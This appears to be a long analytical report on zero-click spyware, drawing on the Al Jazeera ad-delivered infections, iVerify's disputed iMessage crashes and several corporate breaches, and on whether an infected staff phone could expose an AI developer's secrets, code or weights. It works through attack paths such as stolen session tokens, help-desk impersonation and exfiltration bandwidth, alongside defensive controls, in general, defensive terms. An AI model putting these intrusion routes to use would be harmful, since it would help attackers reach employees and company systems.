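The attack affected at least 45 devices. ITPro's *Israeli digital ad agency caught serving first in-the-wild zero-click spyware* refers to phones, but Cadena 3's *Gobiernos utilizan anuncios online para hackear dispositivos con spyware de 'cero clic'* says the devices at Al Jazeera were Windows computers. That fits Recorded Future's *Tracking Candiru’s DevilsTongue Spyware in Multiple Countries*, which describes Candiru's main product as Windows malware. The file the researchers identified as recent Candiru spyware also came from a Windows computer.

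In 2020 the attackers took what they could from personal phones, but in 2024 and 2025 somebody targeted Al Jazeera's computers directly. Candiru's spyware can collect documents, emails, saved passwords and cookies, and record keystrokes and sound, according to Digi24's *O companie israeliană specializată în tehnologia publicitară a contribuit la instalarea*. Azernews' *Israeli spyware firms allegedly hacked Al Jazeera computers through online advertisements* reports that the spyware did collect data from the machines, but nobody has published a list of what it took, and it is unclear which government was responsible.

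Al Jazeera's technical staff started the investigation. Digi24 says they noticed unusual patterns on some journalists' devices in 2024, saw the patterns continue into 2025 and then contacted Citizen Lab. The network's logs recorded devices contacting Discover-Tech's servers, then a server that assessed the device, and then a server that controlled the spyware. An employee's phone on a mobile connection at home would have left no such record with the employer.

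Other organizations may have been targets. ETV Bharat's *Israeli Firm Used Zero-Click Spyware To Hack Phones Using Targeted Ads* (2026), citing the Financial Times, says Discover-Tech aimed hundreds of thousands of ads at staff of organizations including NATO, the European Commission, the chipmaker Nvidia and the chip designer Arm. However, ConsumerAffairs' *Some internet ads aren’t just annoying — they’re dangerous* cautions that the researchers did not establish that every device the ads reached was infected. Most people who received one of these ads got no spyware, so the number of ads is a poor measure of the number of victims. Google has blocked Discover-Tech from its advertising platforms.

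### Unexplained crashes at campaigns, newsrooms and AI companies

One disputed case, if confirmed, would involve frontier AI directly. In June 2025, iVerify (2025) reported signs of zero-click attacks on iPhones whose owners had ties to political campaigns, media organizations, AI companies and governments in the United States and the European Union. It believed attackers had targeted six phones and that two showed clear signs of successful exploitation.

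iVerify's *What’s in a (Nick)name* sets out the technical case. The company had analysed crash data from nearly 50,000 devices between April 2024 and January 2025. On a few of them, the program that handles iMessage traffic had crashed while processing a "nickname update", which tells a phone that a contact has changed their name or picture. iVerify traced the crashes to a flaw that could let one part of the program alter data while another part was still reading it. Someone who sent many updates in quick succession might be able to trigger the flaw and use it as one step in an exploit chain.

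The company found these crashes only on phones whose owners were likely targets for spies. One belonged to a senior EU official, who received an Apple Threat Notification about a month later. On another phone, several folders for message attachments were changed and emptied, starting about 20 seconds after the crash. Known spyware has removed its traces in a similar way.

iVerify had not captured an exploit or an implant. Its report expresses only "moderate confidence" that attackers had compromised at least one phone, which is more cautious than its announcement about two. It also accepts that the owner might have emptied the folders by deleting messages in bulk.

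### Apple's rejection

Apple confirmed the flaw but denied that anyone had used it for an attack. According to Axios' *Researchers uncover possible iPhone spyware campaign inside U.S*, Ivan Krstić, Apple's head of security engineering, said the company had thoroughly analysed iVerify's information and strongly disagreed with the claim. Apple's own data from iPhones pointed to a "conventional software bug", which it had fixed in iOS 18.3. Krstić added that iVerify had not supplied meaningful technical evidence and that Apple knew of no credible sign of an attack.

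Apple is well placed to judge this. It can receive crash reports from far more phones than iVerify can, so it should know whether the same crash also happened to people no spy would have reason to target. It also sends the threat notifications, so it knows what prompted the one to the EU official, who could have been the target of a different attack.

Parts of iVerify's report support Apple's reading. Flaws that depend on two things happening at almost the same moment often cause rare crashes without any attacker. In iVerify's tests, a nickname update arrived only if the sender and recipient had already been in contact. That would hinder a stranger, and the company had not worked out how an attacker might get around it. iVerify also says that the suspicious deletions twice followed a crash by 20 seconds, but its timeline includes a crash log only before the first deletions, and the others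 came about 80 days later.

Apple did not publish the data behind its conclusion, though, and it has an interest in defending the iPhone's reputation. So Apple, like iVerify, is asking the public to trust an analysis that outsiders can't check.

### What would settle the dispute

iVerify relies heavily on the fact that the crashes appeared only on the phones of likely targets. The strength of this argument depends on how many such people were in its sample. If one in ten of the phones belonged to a likely target, the chance that four crashing phones would all do so by coincidence is 0.1⁴, or 1 in 10,000. If half did, the chance is 0.5⁴, or about 1 in 16.

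iVerify says that most of its users are ordinary people, but gives no figure. It also counts employees of technology companies and government agencies among those ordinary users, while treating technology and government connections as signs of risk when the phones crashed. Without a definition fixed in advance, nobody can calculate the odds.

Apple could do the most to resolve this by publishing how many iPhones had the same crash and, without naming anyone, what share of their owners had received threat notifications. If thousands of ordinary phones had crashed the same way, iVerify's argument would fail. If only a handful had, and most of their owners had received notifications, Apple's explanation would look much weaker.

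Direct proof of an attack, such as a captured message containing an exploit or a copy of the implant, would be better still. Network records might also provide proof if they showed a phone contacting a known spyware server soon after the crash, as Almisshal's phone did in 2020. iVerify says it reached the phones too late to collect such data. An independent laboratory could still examine the surviving backup, and the owner could say whether they had deleted the messages.

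iVerify says that outside experts had reviewed its findings, but it describes them as confident that phone compromise is real and happening in the United States, which is a broader claim than that attackers used this flaw. It also suggested that the evidence could point to China, while saying that it had too little to attribute the activity. For now, attacks on AI company staff through this flaw remain a possibility that neither side has proved or excluded. iVerify did not claim that anyone had entered an AI company's systems.

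### Why no public case leads from a phone into a network

None of these cases shows an attacker moving from an employee's phone into the employer's internal network, and there appears to be no other public case of an attacker doing so with a zero-click implant. This may seldom happen, or victims may fail to notice it or choose not to disclose it.

Spyware operators probably don't often use a hacked phone to get into the employer's servers. Someone who spies on a minister or a reporter mostly wants conversations, contacts and sources, which are already on the phone. Using a stolen password on the employer's servers could set off an alarm that leads investigators back to the phone and to an expensive exploit chain. Attackers who want an organization's files can also infect its computers, as they did at Al Jazeera, or exploit the devices at the edge of its network.

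An attacker can also use a phone's contents against an institution without breaking into anything else. In 2025 somebody impersonated Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, in messages and calls to senators, governors and business leaders. According to the Associated Press' *Chinese hackers and user lapses turn smartphones into a 'mobile security crisis'* (2025), the impersonator had apparently obtained the contacts from her personal phone. Nobody has shown that the impersonator used spyware, but an operator with an implant could have copied the same contacts.

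The people who find spyware on a phone usually can't see what the attacker did next. Citizen Lab and Amnesty International examine phones that the owners hand over, and they seldom have the employer's sign-in records. Even those records may not help much, because an attacker with a stolen session token can look like the employee. The Spanish government disclosed its infections about a year after they happened, and by then many organizations would have deleted their logs from the time of the infection.

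A victim may be able to find out little about an attack. In 2022 Citizen Lab said it had warned the UK government about a suspected Pegasus infection on the network of the prime minister's office. The New Yorker reported that British security officials had tested several phones, including Boris Johnson's, but never found the infected device or established what data the attackers might have taken.

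Victims also have reasons not to disclose an attack. Governments usually keep intelligence losses secret, and a company that has lost trade secrets but no customer data may have no duty to tell the public. Kaspersky and Al Jazeera are unusual because one sells security research and the other publishes news, so each had something to gain from disclosure. A company that develops AI models might expect disclosure only to damage its reputation.

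A simple calculation shows how much weight the lack of a public case can bear. The confirmed cases involve five institutions: Kaspersky, the Spanish government, the State Department, Al Jazeera and the European Parliament. Let *p* be the chance that attackers went on from a phone into an institution's network, and *q* the chance that the public would have learned of it. If the five cases are independent:

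chance of no public case = (1 − *p* × *q*)⁵

If the public learns of one such intrusion in four, and attackers entered the network in 10% of cases, the chance of having no public example is about 88%. If they entered it in 50% of cases, the chance is still about 51%. Under these assumptions, the lack of an example makes frequent intrusions somewhat less likely but is far from ruling them out.

If attackers entered the network half the time and the public learned of 90% of intrusions, the chance of having no public example would be only about 5%. Spain and the United States have disclosed so little that a rate that high is hard to believe.

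## Can a compromised phone open a way into an AI developer's systems?

An attacker who controls an employee's phone would still need a separate intrusion to reach an AI developer's source code, training systems or model weights. The phone could at most supply a password, an open session, an approval or useful information, and how far an intruder could get with these depends on the employer's controls.

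### Company mail and chat

If an employer allows work mail and chat on phones, an implant can read them. The employer can only limit what the messages contain and how far back the phone can fetch them.

Old messages may contain passwords or access keys for other systems, because engineers sometimes paste them into a chat to help a colleague. The company can use software to scan messages for text that looks like a key, then cancel the key. Some services also let anyone who can read a user's email reset that user's password. The company can prevent this by turning off such resets and making central sign-in the only way into work services.

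An operator who controls the phone may also be able to send messages as the employee. A request for access to a folder looks ordinary when it comes from a colleague's real account. Staff can check an unusual request by speaking to the colleague in person, but a confirmation from the same phone is not reliable because the operator could have sent it.

Internal AI assistants add another risk. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a report for the US research organization RAND, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) warn that an assistant with broad access to a company's code may reveal parts of it to people who lack permission to see them. If staff can question the assistant from their phones, the implant's operator might be able to as well. The assistant should therefore have no more access than the person asking, and less when the question comes from a phone.

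### Central sign-in

To reach anything the phone's own apps can't open, an intruder has to get past central sign-in, which checks both the person and the device. When the employer enrols a laptop, the laptop creates a private key in its security chip and the employer issues a certificate for that key. At each sign-in, the laptop proves that it has the key. Someone who types a stolen password into an unenrolled computer can't supply this proof, so the service refuses them.

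The service can also check whether the device has current software and an encrypted disk. An implant that controls the kernel can falsify the results, so these checks are better at keeping out unknown computers than at detecting an infected phone. A cautious employer gives phones less access than laptops even when both pass. It might let staff open mail on a phone but reach code only from a managed laptop.

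Short sessions limit the use of a stolen token, and on laptops they add little work for employees. At a company with 2,000 employees, one extra 15-second sign-in per person each day takes just over eight hours of staff time in total.

Central sign-in protects only the services connected to it. If a team uses an online tool that has its own passwords, a stolen password may be enough to open that tool.

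### Breaches that began outside the company's systems

In three well-documented breaches, attackers got into company systems with the help of an employee's personal device or account.

In 2022, an attacker stole backups of customer data from LastPass, which makes a password manager. After stealing source code and technical information from the company, the attacker broke into a senior engineer's home computer. According to LastPass, the attacker captured the engineer's master password and opened the engineer's company password vault, which held keys to the backups. RAND's 2024 study of how to protect model weights cites a press report that a software update could have prevented the hack. LastPass had sensibly limited access to the keys to four engineers, but this engineer could use that access from a home computer.

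In autumn 2023, an attacker entered the customer support system of Okta, which provides central sign-in to other companies, and obtained files belonging to 134 customers. Some files contained session tokens, which the attacker used to take over sessions at five of those customers. An Okta employee had signed in to a personal Google profile on a company laptop and saved the password for a support system account to that profile. Okta thought the attacker had most likely compromised the employee's personal Google account or a personal device. A password saved this way can also sync to the employee's phone, even if the phone has no company apps. Okta later blocked personal Google profiles in Chrome on its laptops.

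In August 2023, an attacker took over the accounts of 27 customers of Retool, which sells tools for building internal business software. The attacker had texted Retool employees, one of whom signed in on a fake page. The attacker then called that employee, posing as IT staff, and obtained another sign-in code. The employee's authenticator app synced its secrets to a Google account, so access to that account gave the attacker more codes.

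None of these breaches began with a phone implant, as far as the companies have reported, although Okta did not establish exactly how its password leaked. But an implant could expose the same kinds of secrets. Hardware security keys and a rule that only managed devices can connect would have made all three attacks much harder.

### Account recovery and the help desk

Strong sign-in doesn't help much if an intruder can persuade the company to issue them new credentials. Employees lose security keys and break phones, so every company needs a way to let them back in, usually through a help desk, and the person asking for help may be an impostor.

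An operator with an implant can prepare well for such a conversation. They may know the employee's manager, current projects and travel dates. They may also be able to read a code that the help desk sends to the employee's phone. Retool said its attacker had imitated a real employee's voice, so a familiar voice doesn't prove identity either.

The employer should therefore make sure that nobody can regain access using only the phone or what is on it. An employee could show identification at an office, or a manager who knows them could confirm the request from a managed laptop. The employer can also wait a day before restoring access to code and training systems, and tell the employee's manager about the change, so that the real employee has time to object if the request was fraudulent.

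Such strict rules are easier to accept if they rarely apply. Suppose a company has 2,000 employees and each security key has a 1% chance of being lost in any month. If each employee has one key, the help desk handles about 20 cases a month. If each has two and the losses are independent, someone loses both in the same month only about once every five months. Employees should keep their two keys in different places so that a thief who steals a bag doesn't get both.

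### Source code and training systems

An employer can restrict source code to managed laptops and give each team only the parts it needs. An engineer who works on the billing page, for example, doesn't need the training code. The server that stores the code can also limit bulk downloads and record who makes them.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, requires additional reviews for some changes to sensitive code and has engineers sign their changes cryptographically, according to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). These controls make it harder for an intruder to alter the code unnoticed, but they don't stop someone with permission to read it from copying it. To protect secrets in the code, the company also has to limit who can read it.

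Engineers who maintain the servers used for training sometimes need administrator rights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend granting these rights for a short period and a stated task, then removing them automatically. An engineer who needs them for two hours a week would have them only about 1% of the time. This helps only if an intruder can't request the rights in the engineer's name, so the employer should require a managed laptop and a hardware key for each request.

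Training systems can also send information to phones. When a training run fails at night, the engineer on call may get an alert that includes the project's name, an error message and a link to a chart. The alert could instead contain only an incident number, and the engineer could read the details on a laptop.

### Two-person approval for model weights

RAND's 2024 study recommends keeping model weights only on servers, not local devices, at the second of its five security levels. Some developers may not meet this standard. The speaker in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and model weights, said that researchers' laptops sometimes still held weights, but expected developers to move them exclusively to data centres. An implant on a phone can't reach weights on a laptop without a separate attack on the laptop.

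At Anthropic, an employee who needs access to model weights must authenticate with a physical security key and give a reason. A second person must then authorize the request, and the access expires after a limited period. An intruder who controls one employee's account therefore still needs someone else's approval.

The risk from infected phones depends heavily on how many colleagues can approve a request and which devices they use. Suppose approval takes only a tap on a phone, and each colleague's phone has a 5% chance of being infected. If the system sends the request to one particular colleague, the risk stays at 5%. If any of ten colleagues can approve it, the chance that at least one has an infected phone is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, assuming the infections are independent. The employer can avoid this risk by having approvers use a managed laptop and a hardware key.

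Approvers also have to read the requests. Someone who receives 40 a day may start approving them automatically, especially if a trusted colleague sends them. Keeping requests rare makes an unusual one easier to notice.

### Why the weights don't leave through the phone

Model weights are far larger than anything investigators have reported an implant taking from a phone. At one byte per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters takes up one terabyte. Over a phone connection of 20 megabits per second, the upload would take:

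8 × 10¹² bits ÷ (20 × 10⁶ bits per second) = 400,000 seconds, or about 4.6 days

One terabyte is also about 385 times the 2.6 gigabytes that attackers took from Pedro Sánchez's phone in their larger theft. Storing each parameter in half a byte would cut the upload to 2.3 days, and a connection ten times faster would upload the original file in about 11 hours. So size alone doesn't make the theft impossible. The bigger obstacle is that the weights aren't on the phone, and an intruder who had broken into the servers would have little reason to send the weights through a phone.

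A server with a one-gigabit-per-second connection could send the same terabyte in just over two hours. Developers can slow this by limiting how much data leaves the systems that hold the weights. Anthropic had introduced preliminary limits by May 2025 and hopes eventually to set them low enough to make it very difficult to steal weights before anyone notices.

The systems that hold the weights also have to send out ordinary traffic, such as answers to customers, so the time needed to steal the weights depends on the spare capacity:

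days needed = size of the weights ÷ (daily limit − ordinary daily traffic)

If ordinary traffic is 10 gigabytes a day and the limit is 20, an intruder can take at most 10 gigabytes a day without interrupting normal service. Taking one terabyte would require at least 100 days. The security team would have that long to notice, provided it adds up the extra traffic over weeks and doesn't just check whether each day stays under the limit.

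Limits on outgoing data do almost nothing to protect algorithmic secrets. A two-kilobyte description of a training method would fit within any practical limit, and an employee may already have discussed the method in a chat on the compromised phone.

### One engineer with three different phones

The employer's choices matter more than the engineer's job title. The table compares an infection under three arrangements for the same engineer, who works on training systems, uses a managed laptop for code and sometimes approves colleagues' requests. It assumes that session tokens last 30 days on the personal phone and 12 hours on the managed one, and that a copied token works on another device.

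| What the operator might get | Personal phone with company mail, chat and approval prompts | Managed phone with hardware-key sign-in | Phone with no company accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work mail and chat | Whatever the apps store or can fetch | Whatever the apps store or can fetch | Only what colleagues send to private accounts |
| Company access after the implant has gone | Up to 30 days with a copied token | Up to 12 hours with a copied token | None, unless a personal account holds work passwords |
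| New sign-ins as the engineer | Possible with the password and control of the prompts, unless device checks stop them | Very difficult without the key and a recognized device | Very difficult, unless account recovery relies on the phone |
| Approval of colleagues' requests | Possible if a tap on the phone is enough | No, because approvals need the laptop | No, because approvals need the laptop |
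| Source code and training systems | Fragments in messages and alerts; more if the systems accept sign-ins approved by phone | Fragments in messages and alerts | Fragments in private messages |
| Model weights | No direct access | No direct access | No direct access |
| Nearby speech, location and private messages | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Switching the engineer from a personal phone to a managed one mainly prevents the implant's operator from using the phone to approve sign-ins or colleagues' requests. The employer also gets more control over updates and can examine the phone if it suspects an infection. An implant on the managed phone can still read the engineer's mail.

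Session length also makes a large difference. An implant that runs for five days may let the operator read company mail for up to 35 days if it is on the personal phone, but for at most five and a half days if it is on the managed phone.

Removing company accounts from the phone takes away most of the written work material an implant could collect, but the implant can still record conversations. Removing them could also backfire, because an engineer who can't read company chat on the way home may start a private group with colleagues, where the employer can't set deletion rules or scan for pasted passwords. The employer also needs to give on-call engineers another way to receive alerts.

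### What AI developers have published

In May 2025, Anthropic introduced stronger protections for the weights of its Claude Opus 4 model and published a detailed description of its controls. It considered six main routes of attack, including the compromise of employees' laptops, phones and other devices. It introduced more than 100 new controls, and 5.2% of its employees worked in security or related roles.

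Several of these controls apply to staff devices. Anthropic uses central sign-in with hardware keys, enforces session timeouts, monitors device health and controls which devices may connect. It also allows only approved programs to run on its devices, and says that this, together with software that looks for suspicious activity, blocks "less sophisticated malware". A zero-click exploit takes over software already on the phone, so a list of approved programs might not stop it.

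The security standard that Anthropic was implementing also required protection against attackers including organized criminals, corporate spies and state programs that use broad, non-targeted techniques. It excluded state programs that specifically target the company, for example through new exploit chains, and about ten non-state groups capable of developing such chains. Anthropic expected testing to confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase these groups' ability to do harm. The exclusions would cover many operators of zero-click spyware, although two-person approval and limits on outgoing data can hinder any intruder.

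Anthropic reported outside audits and several security certifications, and said it regularly hires specialists to simulate attacks. Its account is still mostly self-reported and mainly covers model weights, although the company says its wider security programme protects other intellectual property and customer data.

OpenAI trains employees not to wear its logo outside the office, to use privacy screens on public transport and to wipe whiteboards after use, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint. It also warns them that spies may befriend or try to seduce them, and staff at Anthropic and Google have received similar warnings. These rules make it harder for strangers to identify employees or read their work, but an engineer's phone may still hold a photo of a whiteboard that has since been wiped.

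### RAND's security levels and staff devices

RAND's 2024 study defines five security levels, each meant to stop a more capable attacker. To protect model weights, the second level requires hardware security keys for sensitive access, and the third adds approval by more than one person. The fourth adds hardware that limits how fast data can leave, and it also bans other devices from the area around the weights.

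The study treats staff devices mainly as a possible step towards the weights. It counts breaking into a device as a successful attack if the access brings the attacker closer to the weights, but not if it's a random company device with no useful permissions. The engineer's personal phone that receives approval prompts might meet this test, while the phone with no company accounts probably wouldn't.

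At the third level, RAND tells developers to assume that attackers may have zero-days or other unexpected access. It adds that controls against dishonest employees also help against outsiders who have taken over an employee's device. A company that requires more than one person to copy the weights also stops an intruder who is acting as a single engineer from copying them.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended the five levels in 2026 to what they call algorithmic insights, which are much the same as algorithmic secrets. Staff devices matter more here because people discuss these insights and store them in many places. The paper lists employees' phones, with their cameras and microphones, among the devices an attacker could use for surveillance. Its recommendations for staff devices become stricter at each level, and each level includes the measures from the levels below it.

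| Level | Approximate resources of the attacker | Measures for staff devices |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Detection software on devices that store insights |
| 2 | One skilled professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Central management of phones, tablets and laptops that can reach insights |
| 3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider | No personal devices for AI research; restricted mail on phones, or none |
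| 4 | 100 specialists, one year, up to $10 million | Extra protection on phones used for this work; no personal electronics in certain research areas |
| 5 | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion | No remote work on insights |

Phone spyware doesn't fit neatly into one level. Intellexa's 2021 offer worked out at €680,000 per phone, which is within the third level's budget. The whole package cost €13.6 million, which is above the fourth level's budget, but the buyer could use it in many operations. RAND warns that the full cost of developing an attack is a poor guide to what a state pays for each use, because the state can reuse its tools and staff. A developer that expects governments to target its employees with spyware should probably compare its defences with the fourth level.

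Brass-Gershovich and colleagues accept that an organization may protect different assets at different levels, such as weights at level four and insights at level two. Its engineers could then read research discussions on managed phones. An implant on one of those phones would expose the discussions, but the operator would still face level-four defences around the weights.

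## What inside knowledge would it give about an AI developer?

The operator of an implant on a researcher's phone can learn how the company trains its models, what it plans to release and which employees are thinking of leaving. This knowledge may be worth more to an attacker than any password on the phone. An algorithmic secret can fit in one message or a minute of conversation, so the operator can get it without entering a protected system. The company also can't take back a training method once a rival has learned it, although it can cancel a stolen password within minutes of discovering the theft.

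Stolen model weights are more useful to an attacker who can't train a good model, because the attacker can run them straight away. But weights lose value as developers release better models. A rival that already trains its own models may prefer a stolen method to the weights, because it can apply the method to several generations of models and combine it with its own research.

### Four kinds of inside knowledge

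The most durable inside knowledge is of research methods and results, including failures, which companies seldom publish. If someone mentions at lunch that a team spent two months on an idea that didn't work, a rival who learns of it can avoid the same mistake without seeing any code.

Plans and release dates are useful for a shorter time. A competitor that knows when a model will come out can bring forward its own launch, and a supplier that knows how badly a developer needs its chips can hold out for a higher price. Most of this value disappears once the developer announces the model or signs the contract.

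Security arrangements include who approves access requests, what the security team monitors and how the help desk checks a caller's identity. These details are useful mainly to someone planning a later intrusion.

Personal facts can help an attacker recruit, pressure or impersonate an employee. Randy Watt, whose firm assesses security threats for companies, told the Wall Street Journal that attackers may be looking for personal secrets for blackmail, according to Mint. Messages on the phone can also reveal colleagues' debts or illnesses.

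| Kind of knowledge | How long it stays useful | What the employer can change after a leak |
|---|---|---|
| Research methods and results | Until rivals find the method themselves or a better one replaces it | Almost nothing |
| Plans and release dates | Usually until the company carries out or announces the plan | Dates and negotiating positions, often at a cost |
| Security arrangements | Until the employer changes them | Most of them, if it knows about the leak |
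| Personal facts | Often for years | Very little, though it can warn and support the employee |

### The recorder in OpenAI's conference room

A criminal case from autumn 2026 involves confidential conversations at OpenAI, a frontier AI developer. OpenAI staff found an audio recorder in an executive conference room in San Francisco on about 30 September, according to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). Someone had wrapped it in toilet paper and plugged it into the back of a television. OpenAI concluded that it had been there since about 28 September and that its contents were encrypted.

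On 9 October the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi citizen who had worked at OpenAI as an engineer since July 2025. Prosecutors charged him with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept conversations. He has pleaded not guilty, and prosecutors have yet to prove their allegations at trial.

The Justice Department says that security cameras showed Alfozan near the room on several dates, although he was not authorized to attend meetings there. According to CBS News' *FBI arrests OpenAI employee for allegedly planting recording device in company offices*, the criminal complaint also alleges that he used a productivity tool to look up meeting rooms, calendars and where executives and outside partners met. On 5 October he allegedly entered the room and looked behind the television. The same day, security staff found a similar recorder in a bag he had left elsewhere in the office.

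Meetings in the room often covered proprietary research, product plans, technical progress and dealings with governments, according to the Justice Department. OpenAI said in October that it had "no indications" that the engineer had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data.

In November, prosecutors said his personal computer held hundreds of audio files, according to The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says* (2026). Dozens were recordings of meetings or conversations at OpenAI in September, and prosecutors said many of these involved "what may be trade secrets". He also appeared to have uploaded some recordings to Dropbox. Investigators found a photograph on his phone of a confidential document that seemed to set out the terms of a partnership between OpenAI and another company. Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit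 de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, citing the Financial Times, adds that the recordings totaled more than 160 hours and included at least one meeting between OpenAI and representatives of a foreign government.

OpenAI's statement and the prosecutors' account can both be true, because a recorded discussion isn't model weights, source code or customer data. A company could check all three, find nothing missing and still have lost important research results.

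According to Tom's Hardware's *Saudi OpenAI eavesdropper who bugged company office had hundreds of private recordings* (2026), the indictment of 27 October accuses Alfozan of intercepting conversations, but not of stealing trade secrets or of economic espionage. Prosecutors say he was in frequent contact with people affiliated with the Saudi government while making the recordings. His lawyer says he has no special or covert ties to that government, and the defence has described him as an overly curious tinkerer.

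On 24 November, Magistrate Judge Alex Tse ordered Alfozan's release on a $1 million bond. Hindustan Times' *‘No spy story’* quotes the judge as saying, "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now." The week before, prosecutors had told the court they knew of no evidence that Alfozan had engaged in espionage, stolen trade secrets or worked for a foreign government. At the hearing, though, a prosecutor said investigators had found trade-secret material on Alfozan's computer.

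The next day, prosecutors asked the court to revoke his release. KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* (2026) reports that a judge was due to hear the request on 3 December. The trial is scheduled to begin on 20 January 2027, but the defence plans to ask for a delay. Alfozan faces up to five years in prison if convicted.

### What the case suggests about recorded meetings

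If the allegations are true, an engineer risked his job and his freedom to record conversations in a room he wasn't allowed to use. That suggests he thought the conversations were valuable, though less strongly if he acted out of curiosity, as his lawyers say. Nobody has shown publicly that a rival or a government received the recordings, so we can't infer from the case what they were worth to a buyer.

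It is better evidence that one person can manage a large collection of recordings. Prosecutors say Alfozan had AI-generated transcripts of some of them, and had sorted the files by date and renamed them by content.

An implant that recorded through every working day could collect as much sound in about a month. At 16 kilobits per second, 160 hours of speech takes up about 1.15 gigabytes, less than half the data attackers took from the Spanish prime minister's phone in their larger theft.

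Much of the collection may have had nothing to do with OpenAI. Hindustan Times reports that investigators recovered 540 recordings from one device, but only dozens allegedly captured meetings at the company. If OpenAI's installation date is right, the recorder behind the television had only three days, or 72 hours, to record, so it can't have produced all 160 hours. Earlier recordings or a second device presumably account for the rest.

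The case did not involve phone spyware. Someone with access to the building had to place the recorder by hand, while the operator of a zero-click implant can be in another country. But a recorder in a conference room picks up every meeting held there, and prosecutors say Alfozan recorded many meetings he did not attend. To record the same meetings with an implant, an operator would have to infect the phone of someone who attended and brought the phone into the room.

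### What spies have sought elsewhere

The Google trade-secrets case is firmer evidence that people steal AI know-how, because it ended in a conviction. Mint reports that a former Google software engineer was convicted in January 2026 of stealing thousands of pages of confidential information about the company's AI trade secrets and giving it to China.

ABC News' *Chinese national arrested after allegedly stealing AI trade secrets from Google* describes the original charges against the engineer, Linwei Ding, who developed software for the data centres where Google trained AI models. Prosecutors alleged that he uploaded more than 500 confidential files over about a year while secretly working for two AI start-ups in China, one of which he had founded. One document advertised his experience with Google's computing platform and said that his company needed only to "replicate and upgrade it".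 The charges therefore concerned knowledge of how to build and run a training system, which can help whoever has it train many models.

Spies also want to know what governments and companies plan to do about AI. In October 2026 the security company Proofpoint published research on a group it calls TA419 and links to China. According to Ynet, an Israeli news site, the group's latest campaign targeted fewer than ten experts at several US institutions. The attackers chose them partly because they worked on AI regulation, export controls or the US government's AI strategy.

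In February, the attackers impersonated a known Anthropic employee and asked an expert at a research institute for comments on the use of Claude in military systems. In other cases they posed as former White House science officials. They waited until the target had begun to trust them before sending a link designed to steal the target's sign-in details. Alex Engler, a former White House official, received a message with no obvious warning signs, but it felt wrong to him, and he learned from colleagues that it was fake. There is no evidence that every attempt succeeded.

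The campaign shows that an AI company employee's identity can be useful to a spy. It isn't evidence of an attempt to steal training methods, because these targets worked on policy outside the AI companies. An operator who had read the employee's real messages could have mentioned a shared project or continued an earlier conversation, which would have been harder to recognize as fake. But TA419 ran this campaign without a phone implant, and attackers who can get what they want through ordinary email have little reason to use an expensive exploit chain.

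AI companies also worry about people approaching their staff in person. In one scenario from OpenAI's training, a spy with a child makes small talk with an employee at a San Francisco playground and asks about work. Mint reports that the company also warns staff about people who offer money or eavesdrop in cafés. These scenarios are evidence of what OpenAI fears, but not of how often such approaches happen. An implant could make such an approach much easier to prepare, because the employee's location history and messages might reveal which playground the family visits and when.

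Messages can also show when someone might accept another job. In the OpenAI case, prosecutors say that a member of the Saudi royal family repeatedly tried to recruit Alfozan over WhatsApp for an AI initiative in Saudi Arabia. According to Hindustan Times' *Arrested OpenAI engineer was in touch with a member of Saudi royal* (2026), Alfozan replied that he wouldn't leave OpenAI until his stock vested, meaning until he owned the shares the company had promised him. Recruiting a competitor's engineer is common and usually legal, but anyone who could read such a conversation would learn what was keeping the engineer at the company and roughly when to make an offer.

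### Can a rival use a fragment?

An overheard remark may be useless to people who lack the skill to apply it. Suppose a researcher says, "We add more code to the training data near the end." A listener would still not know how much code the team added, how they selected it, or what else they changed. Experienced researchers may know such details from practice without writing them down. A rival also needs its own training software and enough computing power to try the idea.

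The Google case partly supports this objection. Ding took thousands of pages and could make sense of them because he had worked on the systems himself. A spyware operator may have only a few chats and some muffled speech.

But a fragment can still save a skilled rival some work by helping it choose which experiments to run. Suppose a rival has 20 ideas for solving a problem, only one of which works, and tests them one at a time in random order. It will need 10.5 tests on average to find the right one. If an overheard remark rules out ten of the wrong ideas, the average falls to 5.5, and if the remark identifies the right one, the rival needs only one test. Real research is messier, because several ideas may each help a little and a good idea can fail when someone tests it badly.

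Stolen knowledge that lets a rival skip experiments helps most when the rival has enough computing power to run only a few. A shortage of computing power therefore doesn't make the knowledge worthless, but a rival without enough for the final training run won't get a frontier model from it.

An implant can also fill in missing details over time. If the researcher makes the remark about code on Monday and sends a colleague the exact proportions on Thursday, an operator who still has access to the phone gets both.

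### Doesn't this knowledge leak anyway?

Employees often move between AI companies and take what they know with them. Mint reports that Elon Musk's company xAI sued an engineer who had left for OpenAI, claiming that he had taken confidential files. Apple and OpenAI are in a similar dispute over former Apple employees. *OpenAI Releases Records Disputing Apple's Trade-Secret Account* (Ticong, 2026) noted in August that no court had determined whether anyone had taken or used Apple's trade secrets. That dispute involves hardware, so it is weak evidence of how quickly AI training methods spread.

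Hiring someone who knows a method is usually more useful than an implant, because that person can explain it, notice when colleagues apply it wrongly and help fix the mistake. A company that can make such a hire may gain very little more from spyware.

An implant is more useful to someone who can't hire the right people. A state, for example, may attract few leading researchers, however much it offers. An employee who leaves also stops learning about the old company's work on their last day, whereas an implant can supply new results for as long as the operator keeps it running. The developer knows when an employee has gone to a competitor and can remind them of their obligations or sue, but it may never find out about an implant.

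### What is a secret worth if rivals would find it themselves?

Several companies are working on similar problems, so a rival may discover the same method without stealing anything. In that case, the theft saves it only some time:

months gained = months until the rival would have found the method − months needed to make the stolen version work

If a rival would have found the method in eight months and needs three months to get the stolen version working, it gains five months. It gains nothing if it would have found the method in three months. A vague fragment saves less time than a full description because it takes longer to turn into a working method.

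Even a few months can matter to a company that wants to release a model before its competitors, or to a government that doesn't want to depend on a foreign supplier. A stolen method may also lead the rival to further discoveries. But a secret that gives a developer a large advantage today may be common knowledge a year later, so an attacker has to use it quickly.

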